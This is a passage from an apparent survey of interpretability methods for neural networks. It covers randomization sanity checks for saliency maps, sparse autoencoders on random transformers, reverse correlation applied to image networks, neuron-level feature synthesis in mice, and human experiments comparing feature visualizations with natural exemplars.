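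### Randomizing a network's weights

Psychologists have to simulate a person who has no template, but an interpretability researcher can make an observer without one by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. If the attribution map stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where "saliency map" is another name for an attribution map. They randomized the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, starting from the output, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive contributions when calculating the gradient, hardly changed until the randomization reached the lowest layers. The guided backpropagation maps were among the sharpest and most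 convincing available, but they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize the training images, but it can't learn any real relation between images and labels. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map doesn't depend on that relation.

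A linear unit shows how a map can look similar after the weights are randomized. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so pixel i gets the value w_i x_i. If a white digit fills 20% of the picture and the rest is black (zero), the map is blank outside the digit, whatever the weights are. If the researcher displays absolute values, the maps of two units with unrelated random Gaussian weights have an expected correlation of about 0.58, and both show a recognizable digit. If the researcher keeps the signs, the expected correlation is zero.

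The display therefore affects whether a method passes. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues reported similarity both with and without absolute values. The two results could differ greatly for methods that multiply by the image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, an uninformative map can do very well on the test, because a method that returned new random speckle every time would change completely when the weights changed. Second, randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. A channel that responded strongly to the photograph still does, and will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a correct map should keep some of its structure.

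These objections limit what a researcher can conclude from how much a map changes, but a map that stays the same after all of the network's training has been erased still fails the test. Passing the test, like a high infoVal, rules out only one kind of failure.

### Structure without training

Feature visualization can also produce a clear picture from a random unit. For a linear unit with 4,096 random weights, the best image of a given length produces an activation 64 times the standard deviation of its activations to random images of that length. A strong activation therefore isn't evidence that the unit has learned anything.

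The picture can even look meaningful. Consider a unit that applies one small filter at every position in the image, squares the results and adds them up. If the image wraps around at the edges, the activation is proportional to

Σ_k |W_k|² |X_k|²,

where |X_k| is the strength of wave k in the image and |W_k| is its strength in the filter. For an image of fixed length, the activation is highest when the whole image consists of the wave that is strongest in the filter. The result is a pattern of regular stripes.

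For a one-dimensional image of four pixels and a filter with the arbitrary weights (1, −2, 0, 1), |W_k|² is 0 for uniform brightness, 10 for a wave that repeats every four pixels and 4 for one that repeats every two. Activation maximization therefore returns a multiple of (1, 0, −1, 0) or a shifted version of it, a neat stripe that is not obvious from the weights. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) analysed units of this kind in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* and showed that the architecture makes them selective for stripes even without training.

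The picture correctly describes the unit, which does respond best to stripes, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to detect them. Unlike a person pressing keys at random, a random network has templates, which come from its architecture and its random weights.

### Readable features in random language models

The same question has arisen for language models. Researchers often analyse them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite each of the model's activation patterns as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions seem to have a clear meaning, such as "names of cities". To score large numbers of directions, researchers have a language model describe the texts that activate each one, then test how well a model can predict from the description which other texts activate it.

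In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to transformers whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. In many settings and across a range of model sizes, the scores were similar to those for trained models, and so were the usual measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. High average scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found features the model learned.

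A random model can have readable features because it still receives real text and represents each word by its own random list of numbers. With 512 numbers per word, the similarity between two lists (the cosine of the angle between them) has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A direction that points along the list for "whale" therefore has a similarity of 1 with "whale" and almost none with other words. The description "responds to the word *whale*" is accurate and predicts the feature's response to new texts well, although the model has learned nothing about whales.

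The best reply to the claim that such features are artefacts is that the autoencoder has found real structure, but structure that comes from the text and the architecture. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend using both random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is. A direction that responds to many words for sea animals would be harder to explain without training than one that responds to a single word.

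*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other methods, pointing out that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found "active" points in the fish. With about 8,000 points and a threshold of one in a thousand, we would expect around eight to pass by chance. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

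The comparison with the salmon only partly fits. The salmon's active points were measurement noise, and a proper correction would remove them. The stripes and the whale direction are not chance findings, so they would survive a significance test however much data the researcher collected. The researcher has to compare the trained network with a random one and claim as learned only what differs.

Using several controls can distinguish between more explanations than using just one. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) looks for traces of visual illusions in networks that remove noise from images. It uses randomly initialized networks to separate the effects of training from those of architecture. It also shuffles the pixels of the illusions, compares the illusions with real counterparts, and measures responses to random images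 with the same regions marked. To check whether the results could be due to chance, it uses permutation tests with 10,000 shuffles and corrects for multiple tests.

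## What has reverse correlation found when applied to neural networks?

Borji and Lin compared classification images from neural networks with the networks' weights. They also planted a feature during training and tested whether reverse correlation found it. Psychophysicists can't do either with people, so they can check a person's classification image only against that person's behaviour.

The first comparison used a million random patterns to compute spike-triggered averages for individual units in two small image networks. In the first layer, the averages matched the trained weights. The theory predicts this because a first-layer unit is a linear-nonlinear model.

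Borji and Lin planted a feature in a set of handwritten digits by drawing an x, 3 pixels wide, in the top-left corner of half the zeros and relabelling those zeros as ones. A network trained on this set classified ordinary digits almost perfectly but classified the marked zeros as ones. Its classification images showed a strong spot where the x had been. The method also located a mark on eights relabelled as nines, and one on photographs of birds relabelled as cats. The network's average gradient over the training digits showed the marks too, but more faintly.

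These are real successes, but the conditions favoured the method. Each mark always appeared in the same place, so the noise that resembled it always fell on the same pixels. If the x could have appeared anywhere, averaging would have spread it over the whole image, as happens when a person is uncertain about a target's position.

### Digit-like averages that classify digits poorly

Borji and Lin's main experiment used a network that labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly. They gave it a million images of white noise, sorted the images by the digit the network assigned, and averaged each group. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, and digits started to emerge with only 10,000 noise images. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back into the network, it labelled all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled as a 2.

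They then used these averages as templates for the test digits, as they had with the average digits and the linear classifier's weights. The templates classified only 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The linear classifier, a logistic regression, classified 92.46% of test digits correctly. Its averages didn't look like digits, yet they classified 47.6% correctly. The table also shows the scores for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs.

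| Templates | Digits correct (%) | CIFAR-10 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, white-noise averages | 25.8 | 23.71 |
| Image network, structured-noise averages | 35.5 | 21.67 |
| Logistic regression, white-noise averages | 47.6 | – |
| Logistic regression, actual weights | 83.8 | – |
| Average training image of each category | 63.1 | 28.69 |

Of the two sets of white-noise averages for digits, the one that looked better performed worse. Appearance was also a poor guide to performance for the CIFAR-10 averages. They didn't resemble their categories, perhaps because objects in photographs are less neatly aligned than digits, but they performed nearly as well as the average training photographs. The recognizable digit averages performed far worse than the average training digits.

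The most likely explanation is that the image network is nonlinear, so its gradients around a real digit may be quite different from those around noise. Logistic regression weights the pixels the same way for every image, so results from noise also hold for digits.

Even for logistic regression, the averages scored much lower than the weights. One reason is that, with ten possible answers, the average noise for "3" reflects how the weights for 3 differ from those for the other digits, especially the digits that compete most often with 3 in noise.

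The score may also be poor because rarer answers produce longer templates. For a linear observer with two possible answers and no internal noise, the average noise for an answer has a length of 0.80σ if the observer gives that answer on half the trials, and 2.67σ if on 1% of them. The longer template produces more extreme totals, whether or not the digit is present. Rescaling the averages to the same length would correct this, so part of the poor score may come from the way Borji and Lin used the templates.

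A shortage of trials is a less likely explanation, at least for common answers. If a linear classifier gave one answer to 100,000 of the million noise images, the average of those images would have an expected length of about 1.8σ and a total random error of about 0.09σ across its 784 pixels.

Borji and Lin also tested whether the templates could change how the network classified digits. When they mixed each test digit with the template for another digit, giving the template 80% of the weight, the network classified the result as the template's digit 21% of the time. When they used the average training image of that digit instead of the template, the rate was 99%. However, the average image was much more visible in the mix, so the two changes weren't equally large.

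### Noise that resembles the data

Borji and Lin tried to reduce the number of trials by using noise that already contained some structure. They described each training digit as a sum of 960 small striped patches, found the 250 combinations of patches that accounted for most of the variation between digits, and mixed these at random to make the noise. The resulting averages looked more like digits and classified more digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, the same approach slightly lowered accuracy.

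Some of the improvement in appearance came from the noise itself, since every noise image contained only patterns common in digits. The noise probably contributed even more when Borji and Lin generated it with a second network, briefly trained to reproduce digits. About 100 of these images were enough to produce digit-like averages.

Even with structured noise, networks rarely or never gave some answers. Borji and Lin showed a million structured noise images to several networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet50, assigned no images to 564 of the categories. GoogLeNet put all one million in the same category. The templates from ResNet152 correctly classified about 90 of 50,000 photographs (0.18%), while guessing would get about 50 right.

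A category has no template if the network assigned no noise images to it, but the network may still be sensitive to that category. The noise may never have resembled it closely enough. The noise images were also only 32 pixels wide, while the networks were trained on photographs 224 pixels wide. Even with a simpler set of clothing pictures, a network labelled 484,047 of a million structured noise images as bags and three as sandals, so its "sandal" template averaged only those three.

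One remedy is to add the noise to an image that the network finds ambiguous. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* did this with VGG-Face, a face-recognition network adapted to classify gender. The researchers made a sequence of 500 images in which an average female face gradually becomes an average male one. They chose the 250th, which the network classified as female with a probability of 54%, and added random striped patches at five scales. With an image this ambiguous, noise can change the classification in either direction. Psychophysicists similarly adjust a signal so that people keep making mistakes. The resulting picture describes changes to that one face.

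*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* instead built its noise from voice recordings. It studied classifiers that judge whether someone made a recording before or after losing sleep. The researchers gave each classifier between 9,800 and 20,000 random combinations of the recordings' principal components, then subtracted the average of those classified as "before" from the average of those classified as "after". Positive values mark features that the classifier associates with sleep deprivation. Limiting the noise to these components makes the search more efficient, but the result can contain only patterns built from them.

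### Comparing face networks with people

Researchers have also used these methods to ask whether a network and a person rely on the same information. Xu, Garrod and colleagues trained a ten-layer network to recognize 2,000 artificial faces (*Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, 2018). They generated the images with a computer model of three-dimensional faces, which let them control the age, expression, lighting and viewing angle in each one. The network identified 99% of new images correctly.

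When Xu and colleagues trained the network on only some viewing angles and lighting directions for each face, it had trouble recognizing that face under the others. People show a similar pattern, but further tests suggested that the network used different information. People identify faces mainly from a narrow range of medium-sized detail, while the network used detail of every size, especially the coarsest.

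Xu and colleagues used the bubbles method to find the useful regions at each scale. They tested ten bubble counts, from 200 to 2,000 per image, with 12,000 trials for each. They found no significant regions at the finest scale. The eyebrows and nose mattered at the next scale, and most of the face mattered at the two coarsest scales.

Xu and colleagues' blurring test partly supports this result. Removing the finest scale reduced accuracy only to 97%, as we would expect if the network hardly used it. Removing the next scale as well reduced accuracy to 16%. This second drop may overstate the importance of the eyebrows and nose, because the network hadn't trained on blurred faces and their unfamiliarity could have caused some of the loss.

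Xu and colleagues also compared the bubbles results with class activation maps, an attribution method that uses the activations in a network's last image layer. The two methods highlighted similar regions. Because class activation maps use the whole face, this agreement suggests that hiding parts of the face didn't much change which regions were important. But the maps were only 7 by 7 cells and couldn't separate fine detail from coarse.

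*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu et al., 2021) made a more direct comparison. Fourteen people compared computer-generated faces with their memory of four colleagues. On each of 1,800 trials per colleague, they saw six random faces, chose the one most like that colleague and rated the resemblance on a six-point scale.

The researchers trained five networks on about three million images from the same face generator. All five had the same basic design but different tasks:

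- placing images of the same person close together in the network's activations
- naming the person
- naming the person and six other properties of the image
- reproducing the image
- reproducing the person's face from the front, whatever the angle in the image

For each network and participant, Daube and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the participant's ratings from the network's activations. They then reran the experiment with these models as observers, selecting the face with the highest predicted rating from each set of six. By relating the ratings to the generator's shape settings, they could reconstruct the face each participant seemed to have in mind and a corresponding face for each model.

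The network trained to produce a front view gave the best match to people's reconstructed faces. It also predicted their ratings best, though a simple summary of the pixels using 512 principal components came close. Twelve new people then identified versions of the colleagues seen from the side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. When the viewing angle changed, the pixel summary predicted their answers poorly and the front-view network did much better. Good predictions for the original kind of face had therefore not been enough to tell the two models apart.

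However, the comparison doesn't show which features the networks use for their own tasks, because Daube and colleagues fitted the models to human ratings. Suppose a network's activations represent both jaw width and skin tone, and the network identifies people by skin tone. If a participant judges resemblance only by jaw width, the fitted model will give jaw width all the weight, and reverse correlation will return a face with a distinctive jaw. That picture correctly describes the fitted model and resembles the picture obtained from the participant, but it is misleading about how the network identifies people.

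### Using network features to study people

Random network features can also replace pixel noise in experiments on people. Recovering a letter S from pixel noise took 20,000 trials, and pixel averages can't easily capture a category such as "tree", whose members differ in shape, colour and position. In one experiment, researchers therefore chose random activations for the 1,024 channels in an intermediate layer of an image network, then adjusted an image until it produced roughly those activations. The resulting images were mixtures of textures and parts with no clear object. People wrote down up to three things they saw in each image.

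The researchers converted the words into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and worked out which aspects of meaning went with which network features. This let them estimate the features associated with any word and synthesize a picture. Data for one word also helped with words of related meaning, so the method needed an average of only 37 trials for each concept it successfully reconstructed.

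Other people reliably recognized 270 of 350 pictures when choosing between the correct word and a random one. As with StyleGAN's realistic faces, a recognizable picture is weak evidence by itself, so the researchers also made pictures after shuffling the word data among the trials. For 35 of 45 concepts, people gave the correct word more often for the original picture than for any of three made from shuffled data. For nine of the ten most common words, the estimated associations also predicted better than chance which new images people would label with that word.

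The researchers also checked whether the method had merely recovered the network's own categories. They had the network label the same images and made pictures from its answers. The estimated features correlated more strongly within each group of observers (0.70 on average) than between people and the network (0.48), so the method picked up something specific to people. But it could express this only through features the network had learned, which may have made some categories easier to see than others.

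Researchers have also used networks to evaluate ordinary classification images. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, had people memorize a face and then repeatedly choose which of two noisy faces looked more like it. A face-recognition network measured how closely the averages resembled the memorized face. The similarity stabilized after about 200 trials, but the network couldn't always identify the memorized face.

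### Linear templates and peak images shown to the same neurons

When researchers synthesize an image for a unit in a network, they can measure the unit's activation at every step. They can't run such a long search on a living neuron, so they search in a model of the neuron and then show the final image to the animal. The image may fail to excite the real neuron, so showing it tests the model as well as the image.

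Walker and Sinz ran this test in mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded from the primary visual cortex of five mice viewing about 5,000 photographs, and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used activation maximization on this network to produce a "most exciting input" for each of 750 neurons. They also fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the same recordings to get each neuron's linear receptive field, the counterpart of a template.

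On later days, they gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast and showed them to the same mice. The last three comparisons in the table come from one mouse.

| Compared with | Neurons that responded more to the most exciting input | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best simple striped patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
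| Best patch from 5,000 photographs | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The photograph containing that patch | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The most exciting input usually drove the neuron more strongly than the linear receptive field did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for 512 of the 750 neurons. Walker and Sinz had also favoured cells whose responses the network predicted much better than the linear-nonlinear model did, so the advantage might be smaller in a random sample. The linear receptive fields came from photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how white-noise averages would have performed.

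Walker and Sinz also tested how well the linear receptive fields and the most exciting inputs predicted each neuron's responses to new photographs. They used each picture as a set of weights, multiplied it by the photographs and summed the results. The linear receptive fields predicted the responses better, even though the most exciting inputs excited the neurons more. A high response to the most exciting input is evidence that the image lies near a peak in the neuron's response, but it doesn't make the image a good template for predicting responses to other images.

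They also fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the network's predicted responses and obtained receptive fields nearly identical to those from the mouse. The same network could therefore produce both pictures, so the difference between them doesn't mean that one was wrong.

Searches from different random starts had ended in similar images. Walker and Sinz took this as a sign that these cells had few obvious invariances, meaning changes to an image that leave the response high. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. For each neuron, they synthesized 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but still produced at least 85% of the maximum response in the model.

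In tests on 500 neurons from eight mice, these varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting input. This shows that a neuron's most exciting input can leave out much of what excites it. The results don't show that Walker and Sinz were wrong about the earlier cells, because Ding and colleagues mainly tested cells for which the model predicted a wide variety of effective images.

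Similarity to the most exciting input also predicted the response poorly. Ding and colleagues made control images by changing that input in random directions, keeping each control closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were. The controls produced 55% as much activity as the varied images, and photographic patches chosen to be similarly close produced 63%. A viewer who judged new images by their overall similarity to the most exciting input would have ranked these groups in the wrong order.

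For many cells, one part of the varied images always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain almost any sample of a particular texture. When the researchers applied the texture to the whole image, the response fell to 31% of the response to the varied images. When they kept the fixed pattern and varied only the texture beside it, the response was 86%. They could therefore replace the collection of images with a rule for making new ones, and confirm the rule in the animal.

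Even a full set of images that excite a neuron does not show what suppresses it. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, trained models on recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex. They then searched for images that raised a neuron's predicted activity and for images that lowered it. Many neurons had one feature that excited them and a different one that suppressed them.

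The downward search is informative for these neurons because they fire even when the animal sees a blank grey screen, so their activity has room to fall. In a neuron that is normally silent, suppression may be invisible unless something else excites the cell at the same time. The same is true of a network unit that replaces negative totals with zero, but a researcher can run the downward search on the total before the unit replaces it.

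## Do feature visualizations predict how units respond to natural images?

Feature visualizations help people predict which photographs will activate a unit, but natural exemplars usually help at least as much. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people study a unit's visualizations or exemplars and then judge new photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels inside GoogLeNet, using visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. Participants chose the photograph they thought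 activated the channel strongly, then learned whether they were right.

The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were visualizations and 92% when they were photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the trials they got right, they were less confident with visualizations than with photographs and took about 3.7 seconds longer. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more than the visualizations.

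A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result: they scored 72% with visualizations and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating image as a reference, the scores were 64% and 73%. People who had worked with image networks did no better than people who hadn't. Visualizations that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially clear were not significantly more helpful than those of randomly chosen channels. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to inexperienced participants or an unlucky choice of channels.

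The natural exemplars may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also strongly activating photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that natural images are the right ones to test because people want explanations of how units behave on them. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it doesn't explain why the natural exemplars helped. If a channel's exemplars all show dogs, a person can pick the new dog photograph without knowing whether the channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the grass behind the dog.

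### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that required more than recognizing the object in a photograph. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more, so they had to work out which part of the photograph activated it.

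Five groups of 50 online participants each completed 18 main trials. One group saw nine visualizations as references and another saw nine natural exemplars. A third saw five exemplars and four visualizations, and a fourth saw photographs that were blurred except for the most important patch. The last group saw no references.

Participants were right 68% of the time with visualizations, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with none. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but visualizations were not significantly better than the other three kinds. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores.

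People can do better than chance without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Two simple rules, choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible or the one whose square hides a more uniform area, were each right 63% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, defines an explanation's usefulness as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

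By this measure, the visualizations added about 8 percentage points in the covering task, compared with roughly 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

Natural exemplars also lost their advantage in the covering task. This suggests that some of their earlier advantage came from participants matching whole photographs, which can't help when both choices are copies of the same photograph. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the covering task had no weakly activating references. But photographs kept their advantage in Borowski and colleagues' experiment even when participants saw just one reference, a strongly activating one, so the lack of weakly activating references can't fully explain the change.

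The position of the squares has a large effect on the scores. Fel and colleagues tried Zimmermann and colleagues' placement in a pilot for their experiment on output-layer units. Even people who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often covered only background, so Fel and colleagues moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. In the main experiment, their MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images. Fel and colleagues didn't test natural exemplars, so we can't tell whether MACO images help more than photographs.

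### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reused the task with two different photographs in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Participants answered about 80% correctly with natural exemplars, and visualizations were less helpful for every network. One network had been trained to resist adversarial changes. Its visualizations were more helpful than the ordinary version's, but still much less helpful than its exemplars.

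The networks ranged from GoogLeNet to much larger and more accurate ones, but the newer networks were no easier to interpret. People's scores with visualizations tended to fall as the networks' classification accuracy rose. The visualization method, which researchers had developed mainly on GoogLeNet, may explain some of this decline. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity penalty for each network, but kept most of the other choices.

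They then made the task harder for two of the networks by using less extreme test photographs while keeping the references the same. With natural exemplars as references, accuracy dropped sharply even when the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. With visualizations, a small change like this reduced accuracy almost to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task weren't always easy to interpret in the harder one.

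A simple model shows how much a score can depend on extreme test images. Suppose a unit's activations across photographs follow a bell curve. The highest and lowest activations among 50,000 photographs will then lie about four standard deviations on either side of the average. Suppose also that a participant rates how well each photograph matches the references, that these ratings have a correlation of ρ with the activations, and that the remaining variation in the ratings is random. For two photographs whose activations differ by Δ standard deviations, the probability of a correct choice is

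Φ(ρΔ / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With Δ = 8, a correlation of only 0.16 is enough for 82% correct, and 0.24 is enough for 92%. The same two correlations would give these scores on easier and harder pairs:

| Test photographs | Correct, ρ = 0.16 | Correct, ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| highest and lowest of 50,000 | 82% | 92% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 70% | 79% |
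| two chosen at random | 55% | 58% |

Someone can therefore score 82% on the extremes while knowing very little about how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. Scores for visualizations fell even further than the model predicts.

The harder test could be unfair if a unit responds to something rare. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the top 1% of its photographs could include ten entire categories. If a unit detects only one of them, a photograph at the 99th percentile probably doesn't show what the references show. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of strongly activating images. This is reasonable evidence against a sharp change in behaviour, but photographs along a smooth tail can still activate a unit for different reasons.

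### Answering without knowing the feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can do better than chance on the two-photograph task even with almost useless references. In a null control, they kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People still chose correctly on 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

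People can choose the correct photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other is probably the right answer. The participant learns that the unit isn't a corn detector, but not what it does respond to. The size of the effect also differs between networks. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study (83% against 80%), but lower once Colin and colleagues measured each network against its own control.

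They therefore replaced the choice between photographs with two other tasks. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features were directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in each of six vision transformers. For each feature, people saw a MACO visualization, nine natural exemplars and RISE maps of where the feature was active in those exemplars.

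On the clicking task, where chance is 50, median scores ranged from 71 for the network DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, which was trained on labelled photographs. People can therefore often locate a feature in a new photograph when they are shown its visualization and exemplars. Colin and colleagues always showed the two together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The scores also depend partly on the attribution map used as the correct answer, and fell by 6 to 14 points with a different attribution method.

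Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, but people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those of any other network. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only whether a picture seems clear. For example, the 2026 paper *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* had four people and two AI models describe sets of generated images and rate how clearly each set showed a shared concept. Its results, like the ratings Görgün and colleagues collected for VITAL, can show that viewers understand a picture, but not that the picture predicts a unit's responses.

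### Do visualizations and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualizations without human judges. They reasoned that a visualization of the category "cat" should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. If it activates quite different units, the network may be producing the output "cat" in a way that it doesn't use for photographs.

They took Olah and colleagues' visualizations for the output units of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. In each layer, they measured how similarly two images activated the units, using a rank correlation. They then rescaled the result:

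score = (s_v − s_d) / (s_s − s_d).

Here s_v is the average similarity between a visualization and photographs of the same category, s_s is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and s_d is the similarity between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles the photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a different category would.

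The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. There, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza or aeroplanes were. The scores rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They would accept differences in early layers, which respond to simple patterns, but the low scores extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects.

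This conclusion is broader than the evidence, which comes from the output layer of one network and one visualization method. A visualization of a unit halfway through the network passes through fewer layers and might do better. A picture with low similarity can also still be useful for prediction. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, visualizations of units inside the same network helped people recognize strongly activating photographs.

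Another possible defence is that a visualization may isolate one important feature and so need not resemble a whole photograph, but a small calculation suggests that this could explain the low scores only if the isolation were extreme. Suppose a layer's activations for a cat photograph are the sum of a pattern shared by all cat photographs and an independent background pattern with three times its variance. Suppose also that the cat pattern consists of k equally strong, independent parts, and that the visualization produces only one of them. If photographs of different categories are uncorrelated, the expected score using an ordinary correlation is √(4/k).

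A picture that showed the whole cat pattern without any background would score 2. Another cat photograph would score less because its background would lower the correlation. A picture that isolated one of four parts would score 1, and a picture would have to isolate one part in a hundred to score as low as 0.2. Real layers are more complicated, but the visualizations seem more likely to have scored near zero because they activated many units that cat photographs do not.

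Natural exemplars pass this test easily because they are photographs. Passing it doesn't make them good explanations, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualizations while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

### What a maximum and a minimum leave open

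Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization can guarantee correct predictions. In their analysis, a person knows the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and the unit's activation for each. The person may use any rule to predict the unit's activation for a new image.

Take two linear units, each with two pixels that can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

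A(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)
B(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both units have their maximum activation, 1, at the image (1, 0) and their minimum, 0, at (0, 1). Their visualizations are therefore identical. But the all-white image (1, 1) gives an activation of 0.9 in unit A and 0.1 in unit B. Any rule that uses only the visualizations and their activations must make the same prediction for both units, so it will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Even a prediction of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum will be wrong for one of them.

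Geirhos and colleagues extended this argument with general theorems. A prediction that ignores the pictures and always takes the midpoint between a unit's two extreme activations is wrong by at most half the range. They proved that, for many kinds of unit, no rule based on the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule, there is another unit of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. If the unit is known to be convex, meaning that its activation curves only upwards, this guaranteed worst error falls to a quarter of the range.

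The table shows when the extremes are enough to make the easiest prediction, which is whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What we know about the unit | Can we always tell? |
|---|---|
| nothing | no |
| it is part of a neural network | no |
| its activation never falls as pixels get brighter | no |
| it is convex | no |
| there is a known limit on how fast its activation changes | only if the limit is low enough |
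| it is linear, with several inputs | no |
| it is linear, with one input | yes |
| it is constant | yes |

The result for linear units with several inputs depends on the limits on pixel values. Geirhos and colleagues note that without these limits, or with a suitable penalty, the visualization could reveal the weights. For example, if we instead limit the length of the image to 1, the best image x_max points in the direction of the weights, and for every image within that limit

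f(x) = (f_max + f_min)/2 + (f_max − f_min)/2 × (x_max · x).

The visualization and the two extreme activations determine every response of a linear unit. We can predict its response to a new image by taking a weighted sum of the image's pixels, as with a template. This method isn't valid for nonlinear units, which include most of the units that researchers want to visualize.

The theorems cover the worst case, so they don't show how often visualizations mislead people in practice. They count the error on the single worst image, which may look nothing like a photograph. The theorem about trained networks allows any training data, including data that would produce a peculiar unit. If most real units were as unpredictable as the worst case, Borowski and colleagues' participants would not have reached 82% accuracy, even with extreme test photographs.

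The same reasoning applies to other summaries of a unit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly nearby, so natural exemplars offer no guarantee either. A classification image doesn't offer one either, since a linear unit and a gain-control unit can have the same classification image around grey. The theorems are therefore a good reason to test a picture of an unknown unit on new images before trusting it, but they don't favour one kind of picture over another.

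### Separating causes from correlates

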